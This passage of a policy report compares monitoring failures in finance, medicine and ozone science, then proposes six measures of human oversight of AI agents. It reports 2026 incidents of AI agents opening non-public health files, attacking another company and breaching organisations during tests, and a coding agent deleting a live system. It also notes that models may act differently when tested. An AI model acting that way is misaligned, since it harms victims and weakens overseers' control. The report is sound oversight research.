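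This began to happen in September 2022, after the government announced large tax cuts. In *Risks from leverage*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2022) says that the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. The worst problems were in pooled funds, which made up only 10–15% of the LDI market and each served many small pension schemes. These funds typically gave schemes a week or two to send more money, which was far too slow. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days to stop the spiral.

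The usual measure of a pension scheme's financial health, its assets relative to the cost of its pensions, would have given little warning. Higher interest rates reduce that cost, and Breeden notes that a lasting rise would have improved most schemes' finances. But the funds lacked cash they could obtain within days.

Four years earlier, in 2018, the Bank had warned that borrowing by pension schemes and other non-banks could lead to sudden demands for collateral and forced sales, and it had called for more comprehensive monitoring. The *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2018) shows that the governor and the chancellor discussed the Bank's assessment that December. The Pensions Regulator surveyed pension schemes in 2019.

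The Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023) calls this work a missed opportunity because it concentrated on large schemes, which seemed to have the risk under control, and because nobody set up regular data collection afterwards, so borrowing grew without regulators seeing it. The worst trouble came in pooled funds used by small schemes, although some large schemes' funds also sold gilts in the crisis, which made the pooled funds' position worse.

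The committee attributes the lack of follow-up to gaps in the arrangements for managing risks to the whole financial system. The Pensions Regulator could issue guidance to schemes but could not check how far they followed it. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee did not recommend until March 2023 that the regulator's remit should include financial stability.

### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life-science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into those industries. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review.

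The core deposit ratio, a measure supervisors commonly used, made Silicon Valley Bank look safe. It divides a bank's supposedly stable deposits by its total assets. It excludes deposits arranged by brokers and large fixed-term deposits, because these tend to leave when better rates appear elsewhere. Silicon Valley Bank had few of those, but its deposits were concentrated in accounts above the government insurance limit, and many of its customers belonged to the same network of investors and start-ups. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, which together made up about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, when Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

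The bank's own indicators had given warnings. It had exceeded its limit for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers dealt with a breach by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. From July, the bank repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and managers switched to milder assumptions. Both changes improved the measurements more than they reduced the risk, as Goodhart's law predicts.

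Supervisors also knew about the interest-rate problem. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that they found weaknesses during examinations in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. Its *Additional Topics* says that an internal risk council had planned to make interest-rate risk a watch area that year. From the second half of 2022 into 2023, supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement on the bank's wider management failings, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

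The Federal Reserve blames a supervisory culture that sought consensus and kept gathering evidence, along with policies that reduced the burden on banks. Supervisors had also rated the bank satisfactory when it was smaller, and a new team hesitated to reverse that judgement quickly.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors were assertive enough, but about the wrong risks. They concentrated on compliance processes, governance and immaterial matters, and did not rank their demands by importance. The two explanations call for different remedies. Supervisors who were too timid needed stronger backing to act, but if they were looking at the wrong things, that backing might only have added to the 31 existing findings without changing the bank's finances. There is evidence for both explanations, since supervisors had seen the interest-rate weakness but did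 not consider it a material risk until late 2022.

### A resistance gene in stored samples

In the financial cases, somebody had described the danger in advance, but nobody had described *mcr-1*, a gene that protects bacteria against colistin, an old antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections resistant to almost all other drugs.

Farmers in several countries gave the antibiotic colistin to pigs and chickens. Scientists had seen bacteria become resistant to it, but only through mutations in their chromosomes, which do not pass easily to other bacteria. In November 2015, Yi-Yun Liu and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the resistance gene *mcr-1* sits on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can copy to one another. They had found the gene in *E. coli* from 21% of the pigs they sampled in China, 15% of raw meat samples and 1% of samples from hospital patients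 with infections.

Once laboratories knew the gene's sequence, they could search for it in material they already had. Within weeks, Danish researchers found it in stored genetic data from one patient and from imported chicken meat, some of it dating from 2012. Chinese researchers later found the gene in bacteria collected from chickens in the 1980s. It seems to have been rare until about 2009, so it spread more widely for perhaps six years before anyone identified it.

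Resistance surveillance missed the gene partly because many laboratories did not test for colistin. Doctors rarely used the drug, and a common test, in which a drug spreads from a paper disc, works poorly for it. Laboratories that did find resistance could attribute it to an ordinary mutation.

China responded fairly quickly after the discovery, and in 2017 it stopped allowing colistin as a growth promoter in animal feed. Yang Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the share of *E. coli* samples from pigs that were resistant to colistin had fallen from 34% in 2015–16 to about 5% in 2017–18. The study had no comparison group of farms that kept using colistin, but the fall was large and came soon after the ban, so the ban probably explains much of it.

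### How an ozone measurement led to a treaty

Monitoring of the ozone layer succeeded, although it began with a miss. British scientists had measured ozone above Halley, an Antarctic research station, since the 1950s. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* that October levels had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200.

A NASA satellite had recorded the same fall across a much larger area. But its designers had not expected such low values, so its software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. Independent measurements from the ground station at Halley made it hard to dismiss the satellite readings as a fault.

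Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the paper and before scientists had fully settled what caused the hole.

Other factors besides the measurement helped them act so quickly. Chemists had predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, so the finding fitted a known mechanism. Governments had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months before the paper appeared, which gave them a forum for negotiating limits. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The IMF had a warning from its own chief economist but none of these advantages.

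### How long AI companies took to find out

Detection lag is the time from an event until those who should act on it discover it or are told about it. Several incidents with AI systems in 2026 allow a rough comparison of these lags.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Google also disclosed test breaches months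 after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44–74 days |
| | | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| | | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days from the start |
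| Anthropic's earliest test breach | April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | 91–120 days |

The 84 days in the Medicare case include two delays. OpenAI took at least 44 days to find out, and then at least another 10 to tell Australia. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but shortening the second requires a rule about when to notify those affected. A company might reasonably want a few days to check what happened first, but the victim cannot look for damage or fix the weakness until it is told.

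Hugging Face's experience suggests that a victim can sometimes detect an incident sooner than the company whose agents caused it. But relying on victims is a poor basis for a monitoring system, because many organisations have weaker security than a technology company. Tests are a particular problem because a company that believes a test is sealed off has little reason to look for effects outside it.

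These lags probably understate the usual delay, because any list compiled in 2026 leaves out that year's undiscovered incidents, which will have the longest lags. The incidents show that a company able to stop a system can fail to do so for weeks because it does not know that it should. They are poor evidence about loss of control in this report's sense, since OpenAI could still contain its agents once it knew what they were doing.

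### Counting AI incidents

Three public projects try to collect such cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers news articles and groups those about the same event. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from the public, and its editors decide which to include. The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches users' publicly posted conversations with AI systems for signs of deception and other worrying behaviour.

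Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) report in *Signals in the Noise* that the observatory has documented hundreds of incidents. Their paper is based partly on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigations and AI. They rate transcripts from users as easy to collect and highly informative, and incident databases as equally easy to use but less useful for detection. An employee of the centre that runs the observatory advised them throughout, so their assessment of it is not independent.

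All three projects depend on somebody noticing an event and making it public. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt the system that customers were using, which caused a 13-hour outage. Customers are much more likely to notice an outage like that than an agent reading a file it should not have opened. None of the three projects could have listed the Medicare incident until somebody disclosed it.

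A rise in the number of reports can therefore mean more events or more attention:

reports = events × share of events that someone reports

Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year and people report 2% of them, which gives 20 reports. The next year there are 60 reports. There may have been 3,000 incidents, or there may have been 1,000 again, with 6% reported because journalists took more interest. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because companies may disclose less if they fear lawsuits.

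An analyst can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 200 incidents, the other lists 150, and 50 appear in both. The second database contains a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is 150 divided by 0.25, or 600. The two databases together list 300, so half are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping.

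The method assumes that the databases find incidents independently. If both rely on newspapers, they will both include famous cases and miss obscure ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. In this example, 600 would be closer to a minimum. Comparing a database of news reports with a sample of companies' internal records would work better, if companies allowed it.

Detection lags also distort the most recent figures. If people report only a quarter of incidents within a month, 20 known incidents from last month point to an eventual total of about 80. An analyst who compares last month's 20 with a complete count of 60 from a year ago would think incidents had fallen sharply when they had risen. To avoid this, a database needs to record both when an incident happened and when it became public.

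Even a complete count of incidents would need a denominator, such as the number of hours agents worked. AI companies have that figure, but the people who run incident databases generally do not.

### Five kinds of miss

Most of the failures described here fall into five groups. An activity may lie outside reporting requirements. Harm may pass between sectors that different bodies monitor. An organisation may not discover that it depends on something until that thing fails. People may treat a calm period as proof of safety. Or somebody may give a warning that nobody has to act on.

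| Kind of miss | IMF | Pension funds | Silicon Valley Bank | *mcr-1* | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the reporting boundary | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Links between sectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden dependence | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Calm taken for safety | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Warning without a responder | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |

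This grouping came after the failures, so unsurprisingly most of them fit it. Five cases are also too few to show how common each kind of miss is. The exceptions are more informative because they suggest which remedies would not have helped.

Extending the reporting boundary would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, which was already well inside it. The Federal Reserve had enlarged the team supervising the bank from about eight people to 20. But a modest extension could have helped a great deal with the pension schemes. Britain had 5,131 of them in 2022, and a random survey of a few hundred would have included many small ones. The Pensions Regulator could then have asked how quickly they could send money to their funds.

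Every column shows links between sectors, but they took different forms. The IMF's economists worried about a fall in house prices, but they looked almost entirely at how it would affect spending and growth, and paid little attention to the banks that had lent the money. In the pension case, one authority supervised the schemes and another watched the market in which their funds had to sell. The AI companies' tests affected organisations that had no part in them. A new indicator for each sector would not have solved any of these problems unless somebody also had the job of asking how trouble in one sector would reach another.

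Of the problems that monitoring misses, drills are best at finding hidden dependence. Silicon Valley Bank did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, and it lacked the arrangements to do so quickly. Supervisors had pointed out gaps in its emergency funding plan in November 2021, and the bank had only partly fixed them when it failed 16 months later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. Many pension schemes likewise had enough assets but could not move them in time, which a practice request for cash would have revealed beforehand.

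A calm period can be most misleading when it looks like success. In 2007, IMF staff were reassured by low volatility in European markets. They also urged Germany and Canada to catch up with the higher profits of American and British banks, and a senior IMF official later admitted that those profits had been a warning sign. An organisation could make the same mistake with an AI system that has run for two years without a serious error, especially if the organisation has cut the number of people checking for errors. Bollinger and colleagues report from interviews that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful. They therefore recommend monitoring how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does.

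The lack of anyone responsible for responding explains the pension case better than the banking one. The Bank of England's warning in 2018 led to a survey, but nobody had a clear duty to follow up. The Federal Reserve had the duty and the power to make Silicon Valley Bank change, but no deadline. Danish officials can give a pig farmer nine months to reduce antibiotic use. A similar time limit for supervisors might have forced an earlier decision about the bank, though it could also have led them to issue more trivial demands that were easy to resolve.

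Two of the failures don't fit the five groups well. In one, managers at Silicon Valley Bank received a warning and changed the measurement. An extra indicator would not have prevented this if the managers also controlled its assumptions. Supervisors could have reduced the problem by recalculating the results with the old assumptions after every change.

The other is *mcr-1*, which the table lists as outside the reporting boundary. That is true only in the sense that nobody can require reports of an undiscovered gene. Laboratories could trace its history because they had kept their samples. The closest equivalent for AI is a full record of what agents did. An organisation that deletes those records after 30 days cannot investigate an incident like the Medicare one, which took OpenAI at least 44 days to discover.

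## A worked indicator set for four sectors

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found that human oversight of AI agents is not yet a measurable requirement. There are no concrete expectations about when people should intervene, what they should be able to reverse, or who is accountable. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that few include a way to measure whether they work.

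The six measures below show what a measurable requirement could look like in finance, media, administration and defence. They draw on tests, logs, registers and incident reports that researchers and authorities already use, but no authority uses the six measures as a set.

### Six measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective delegation | Decisions AI settles alone, plus AI drafts that people approve without an effective check | All decisions of the same type | Decision logs and seeded-error tests | Sector supervisor |
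| Errors caught by reviewers | Seeded errors that reviewers formally reject | All seeded errors | Seeded-error tests | Independent auditor |
| Fallback capacity | Cases staff decide correctly in a day without AI | Cases that arrive on a normal day | Unannounced drills | Independent auditor |
| Concentration on one model provider | AI-assisted decisions that depend on the most-used provider | All AI-assisted decisions | Supplier registers and decision logs | Sector supervisor |
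| Deployment without independent evaluation | Systems in use that no outsider has tested as deployed | All systems in use | Registers and site visits | Independent auditor |
| Unauthorised actions and detection lag | Confirmed actions beyond an agent's permission, with the days until discovery and until notification | Hours that agents worked | Agent logs and incident reports | Incident-reporting body |

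The phrase "decisions of the same type" keeps a bank from counting loan applications together with board decisions. The second measure needs a companion figure for correct drafts that reviewers reject. An organisation cannot calculate its sector's concentration on its own, because it does not know which providers the others use.

The words "as deployed" matter most in the fifth measure. The panel argues that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. A benefits office therefore cannot rely on a developer's tests of the underlying model. Bollinger and colleagues likewise say that most safety work examines models in a laboratory before release, but trouble may begin when a model has to work with an institution's old software and staff who do not fully understand the model.

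The fifth measure, like the planetary limit on untested chemicals, tracks how much is unknown rather than how much harm occurs. It can fall to zero while dangerous systems stay in use, particularly if some AI models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as the panel warns they may.

The sixth measure combines a rate with a delay because a clean record for the last month means little if an organisation took three months to discover its past incidents.

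### What they mean in each sector

| Measure | Finance | Media | Administration | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective delegation | Loan applications AI settles in practice | Articles published without real editing; viewing time an algorithm directs | Benefit claims AI settles in practice | Proposed targets approved without an effective check |
| Errors caught | Wrong recommendations on invented applications | False claims planted in draft articles | Wrong decisions planted in draft letters | Civilian objects marked as military in an exercise |
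| Fallback capacity | Applications staff can decide by hand | Pages editors can fill without AI | Claims staff can decide by hand | Missions a unit can plan in time without AI |
| Concentration | Share of AI-assisted lending that depends on one provider | Share of AI-assisted articles that depends on one provider | Share of AI-assisted claims that depends on one provider | Share of AI-assisted planning that depends on one provider |
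| No independent evaluation | Lending and trading systems | Drafting and recommendation systems | Systems that affect what people receive | Systems that propose targets |
| Unauthorised actions | Payments outside an agent's limits | Articles an agent publishes without permission | Personal files an agent opens without permission | Actions outside a commander's orders |
| What no outside body could collect today | Incidents at AI suppliers that supervisors do not oversee | Test and drill results from newsrooms that do not volunteer | The full share of untested systems, because registers are incomplete | Any of the six, without security clearance |

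The last row is a judgement based on existing surveys, registers and logs. Finance has the fewest gaps because its supervisors can already demand information from the firms they oversee. Even there, members of the Financial Stability Board reported difficulty monitoring AI suppliers outside financial regulation.

Media is harder to monitor because researchers can estimate how much newspaper text AI writes, but they cannot plant errors in a newsroom's drafts without the editor's consent. A government could perhaps order newspapers to take part, but this would give it a reason to inspect articles before publication, which could harm a free press more than the missing data would. A voluntary scheme run by a trade body would be safer, although careful newspapers would be the most likely to join.

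In defence, outsiders cannot be sure which systems are in use, and the UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded authority. It calls for a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment in military systems, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it. Armed forces would have to begin those studies themselves, and soon, because a study that starts after adoption has no baseline.

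Records from AI providers would fill few of these gaps. The panel found no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and providers may be unable to see how organisations use models they download and run themselves. Most of the six measures therefore rely on the organisation that uses the system.

### The benefits office

A hypothetical office decides 1,000 benefit claims a month. An AI system drafts 700 of the decisions, but a human reviewer signs all 1,000, so the office's entry in the public register shows no full automation. Auditors plant errors in 50 of the drafts, and the reviewers catch the errors in 15 of them, or 30%.

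The calculation is:

effective delegation = share fully automated + (share AI drafts × share of seeded errors missed)

For this office, the estimate is 0 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. At that rate, AI settles about 490 claims a month that the register lists as settled by people.

Fifty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 18% to 45%, so effective delegation could be from 39% to 57%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, that range would narrow to about 44% to 53%.

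The bigger uncertainty is the formula's assumption that missed errors can stand for unexamined decisions. This is exactly right if reviewers catch every error in the drafts they read and sign the rest unread. Real reviewers also miss errors in drafts they have read. Suppose they read 60% of the drafts and catch half of the errors in those. They still catch 30% of errors overall, but only 28% of the office's decisions go unexamined.

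In that case, the 49% would still be meaningful as the share of decisions in which an AI error, if there were one, would survive review. That is arguably the more useful figure for a claimant, who gains little from a reviewer who reads the file but misses the mistake. Managers, though, need to know whether reviewers are not reading the drafts, which more time would help, or are reading them and still missing errors, which calls for better information or training. Records of how long each file stayed open would help show which is happening.

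Both readings fail if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors but only 10% of the subtler errors the system actually makes, a real error would survive in 63% of decisions. The formula also counts the 300 claims that people draft as fully human, even if the caseworkers begin with an AI summary of the file.

A test result can also go out of date, so an office that passed two years ago needs to take the test again. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons monitoring is hard to sustain, including drifting attention and anomalies that come to look familiar.

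### When more automation means more control

The office could lower its effective delegation by automating more claims openly. Its reviewers have 175 hours a month for the 700 drafts, or 15 minutes per draft. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many verification requests may approve them by rule of thumb. The UN panel found that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes. The panel would concentrate people on cases that are uncertain, depend heavily on context, need ethical judgement or cannot yet be verified automatically.

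Suppose the office lets AI settle the 350 simplest claims alone and gives reviewers 30 minutes for each of the other 350 drafts. If reviewers now catch 90% of errors, effective delegation is 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 38.5%. The register would show full automation rising from zero to 35%, although AI would be settling fewer claims in practice. Any catch rate above 60% would bring effective delegation below its earlier level of 49%.

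This would be a bad trade-off if the simple claims were not simple, or if the law entitled every claimant to a human decision. But it shows why the office should publish the parts of the calculation along with the total. An office that openly automates 49% of its claims and drafts the rest by hand has the same total as the original office, but a claimant there can at least find out if no person made the decision.

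### One index or a count of breaches

A government that collected these measures in four sectors would probably want a single headline figure. It could borrow the method of the CISS, the European Central Bank's stress index, which gives scores more weight when they move together. Miglietta and Venditti (2019) adapted this method to Italy in *An indicator of macro-financial stress for Italy*.

Suppose each of the four sectors scores 0.5 and has a weight of 25%. Each weighted score is 0.125. If the sectors are uncorrelated, the index is the sum of four squares:

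4 × 0.125² = 0.0625

If they are perfectly correlated, it is the square of the sum:

(4 × 0.125)² = 0.25

The same four readings give an index four times as high. This makes sense in finance, because trouble in several markets at once is more dangerous than trouble in one. It might also make sense for AI, if four sectors that depend on the same provider could fail together.

However, the method fits slow-moving delegation badly. If all four scores rise to the maximum of 1 but remain uncorrelated, the index is again 0.25. A country in which every sector had reached its worst reading would score no higher than one with four middling sectors that moved together. Financial stress comes and goes, so correlations help show how it spreads. But delegation may rise in every sector for years, which would make the sectors highly correlated even if they had no connection with one another.

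Data would also be too scarce. Markets produce prices every day, while an office might hold one drill a year. After five annual readings, an estimated correlation of 0.5 between two sectors would be consistent with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.96. The scores would also be unreliable at first, because the CISS ranks each reading against the indicator's own history. With only two readings, the lower scores 0.5 and the higher scores 1, whatever their values.

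Equal weights would not guarantee equal influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) found that the stated weights in composite indices hardly ever match each component's actual importance, because the components are correlated and some vary more than others. If the finance score ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 while the administration score stays between 0.45 and 0.55, the index will mostly follow the finance score.

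The simpler alternative is to set a limit for each sector and count how many exceed it. With a limit of 0.6, four scores of 0.5 produce no breaches, whether or not the sectors are correlated. If administration then rises to 0.9 while media falls to 0.1, the index under perfect correlation stays at 0.25, but the count rises to one, and the breach shows which sector needs attention. As with the planetary boundaries, though, the count would not change if administration worsened from 0.61 to 0.99.

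Counting breaches seems better here than combining the indicators into a single index, as long as the full table appears beside the count. Somebody has to respond to each breach, and an official can act on "reviewers in benefits offices catch 30% of errors" much more easily than on "the national index is 0.16".

Six measures in each of four sectors would give 24 chances of a false alarm. If each measure had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, at least one would signal in 71% of quiet periods. Requiring two breaches in the same sector would reduce this to about 12%. But nobody could check the 5% rate against experience, so the rule would be a way to ration attention, and its accuracy would be untested.

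### Choosing the thresholds

Three kinds of threshold would suit different measures.

A floor is the minimum human participation that a society will accept. Moon and Boudreaux would let it vary by field, according to what people consider legitimate and what must remain reversible. They suggest that the US standards agency, NIST, could add the make-up of decisive coalitions to the dimensions of AI risk it measures. A floor that only required a human signature would change nothing at the benefits office, which already meets that requirement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against placing experts in a chain of decisions merely to absorb liability, without real control over the outcome. A floor should therefore specify what reviewers must achieve, such as catching at least 80% of planted errors, with a separate limit on how many correct drafts they reject.

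A trigger based on the trend is useful where nobody knows which level is dangerous. The supervisor might investigate whenever an office's catch rate fell by ten percentage points between tests. If the true catch rate stayed at 30%, a fall that large would happen by chance about 15% of the time with 50 planted errors per test, and less than 2% of the time with 200.

A trigger like this can miss the gradual decline it is meant to detect. If the catch rate fell from 70% by two points a year, it would reach 30% after 20 years without setting off the alarm. The supervisor should also compare each result with the first.

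A cautious limit, modelled on the planetary boundaries, suits the indicator for systems deployed without independent evaluation. For systems that decide benefits or propose targets, the limit could be zero. A single unevaluated system would breach that limit, so the supervisor would also have to publish how many such systems there were and how many people they affected.

A threshold for fallback capacity can be based on the workload. The benefits office receives 50 claims each working day. If staff can decide 30 a day without AI, fallback capacity is 60%, and the backlog grows by 20 claims each day of an outage. Suppose 25 of the 50 are urgent because the claimants cannot pay for food or rent. Staff can handle those for as long as the outage lasts, but other claimants will wait longer every day. A ministry could set the minimum fallback capacity at the number of urgent claims, plus a margin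 for illness and mistakes.

### Who collects and who must respond

The UN panel could help define the measures, but its task is to assess evidence and it may not prescribe policy, so it could not order an office to run a drill or make anyone act on the result. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel notes that existing evidence of AI's effects on people and societies consists of snapshots and does not show how those effects accumulate over time. A yearly assessment could track that accumulation only if someone else took the same measurements in the same way every year.

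Bollinger and colleagues propose a dedicated international monitoring body. It would be a federation independent of AI developers and of any one country, funded at first by philanthropy. It would work from public traces and rely on national AI safety institutes for access to data that companies keep private. Bollinger and colleagues consider some of the traces easy to collect, including procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. These could show an office's growing dependence on AI even if its register entry never changed.

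This design would give outsiders a view that developers do not control. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources can reveal anomalies but cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most informative records are private. Nobody has validated the framework against a real case, since there is no confirmed case. A federation would be better at noticing that an agent has connected to an unexpected server than at noticing that a caseworker has stopped reading.

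Sector supervisors and public auditors are better placed to find the caseworker. They already have legal access to banks and government offices, and they could add a few questions to existing inspections. The Financial Stability Board suggests that adding questions to existing monitoring may be more efficient than starting new surveys. It has also published a common format for reporting operational and cyber incidents, which other sectors could adapt so that an agent's mistakes at a bank and at a ministry are recorded in the same way.

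Supervisors could collect logs and supplier data, auditors could run the tests and drills, and a national body could publish the combined table and examine how trouble in one sector might spread to another. The organisation under review should not choose the planted errors or the day of the drill. In defence, scrutiny would have to come from inspectors and legislators with security clearance instead of the public.

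Each threshold also needs a named responder and a deadline. If the auditor found that the benefits office's catch rate was below the floor, the ministry might have three months to give reviewers more time, reduce the number of AI drafts, or openly automate the simple claims. If the office failed a second test, the ministry would have to suspend AI drafting for the claims where mistakes do the most harm.

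That last step is possible only if people can do the work. With a fallback capacity of 60%, a complete suspension would leave 400 claims undecided after a month. The office would then have to choose between unchecked decisions and late ones. Fallback capacity therefore needs attention before the other measures worsen, because it determines which responses are still available.

### The case against the scheme

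Some of the objections are practical. If an auditor needs 45 minutes to prepare a realistic error and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on it, 200 errors a year take 200 hours, a little more than one month of the office's review time. Four drill days a year would delay 80 claims. A large office could probably manage this. A town hall that decides 20 claims a year could not learn anything from 200 planted errors, and would have to pool its results with other towns.

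The indicator would be easy to game. If the office relabelled 500 of its 700 AI drafts as "human drafts with AI research", effective delegation would fall from 49% to 14% without any change in how people worked. Auditors could compare the new figures with software logs and spending on AI, but organisations could still dispute the definition of a draft. They would have the most reason to do so where a breach had real consequences, so a scheme with stronger powers would also face stronger pressure on its data.

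The need for secrecy is a problem outside defence as well. A fraudster who knew that reviewers missed 90% of one type of error would try that type first. Auditors could publish totals and keep the details confidential, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

The premise of the scheme may also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment that leave out how technology is embedded in society. Courts, professional bodies, unions and customers might all stop delegation well before people lost control, which would make a costly monitoring system unnecessary. This is a good reason to start with a few offices, but a weaker reason to measure nothing, because readings that levelled off in offices with strong unions or active courts would be some of the best evidence that the critics are right.

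The most serious objection to a table of AI measures is that it could falsely reassure people. Danielsson makes a similar complaint about the ECB's stress index, which is too low before a crisis. Suppose finance and administration each score 0.3, while media and defence supply no data. A ministry that averaged the available scores would report 0.3. If the missing scores could be anything from 0 to 1, the true average lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The ministry should print the empty cells as unknown, but readers tend to remember the average and forget that two sectors are missing from it.

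An organisation might also relax after good readings. A bank that passed every drill for five years could decide to cut the experienced loan officers who were the reason it passed. Auditors would notice at the next drill, but by then the officers might have taken other jobs.

### What the set would still miss

All six measures start from decisions or systems that somebody has already listed, so they miss the advice that people get from chatbots at home, or a company's use of AI to write to every member of a legislature. They would also have trouble registering decisions that disappear. If the benefits office abolished its appeals panel, the number of human decisions would fall, but the panel would drop out of the denominator too, and effective delegation might hardly change. Sharma and colleagues point out that as people lose their place in central systems, they have fewer ways to influence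 those systems. A count of decisions would capture little of that loss.

The largest gap in the set is AI's influence over which options people see. Suppose the law allows the benefits office to offer five kinds of help: cash, rent support, training, childcare and debt advice. The AI system's drafts propose only cash or rent support. Each draft is lawful, and what it says is accurate. Suppose also that the reviewers read everything carefully and catch every planted error, so effective delegation is zero. They could do all the work by hand, an outsider has evaluated the system, and no agent has exceeded its permissions. Yet a mother who could have gone back to work with childcare is never offered it, and no measure in the set records this.

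Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers design tests to detect when AI systems shape the options that reach human decision-makers. The earlier check for agenda control, in which caseworkers list the suitable kinds of help before they see the AI's draft, would be a start. If caseworkers listed childcare for 20 of 100 claimants and the drafts never included it, the office would have found the problem.

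The test depends on caseworkers knowing about all five kinds of help. After ten years, newer staff may have learned the job from drafts that mention only two. Their lists would then match the system's almost perfectly, and the auditor would record no missing options. The auditor could instead check the law itself, or ask claimants and outside advisers what help they had looked for. The advisers' answers would be less useful if they had begun to use the same system.
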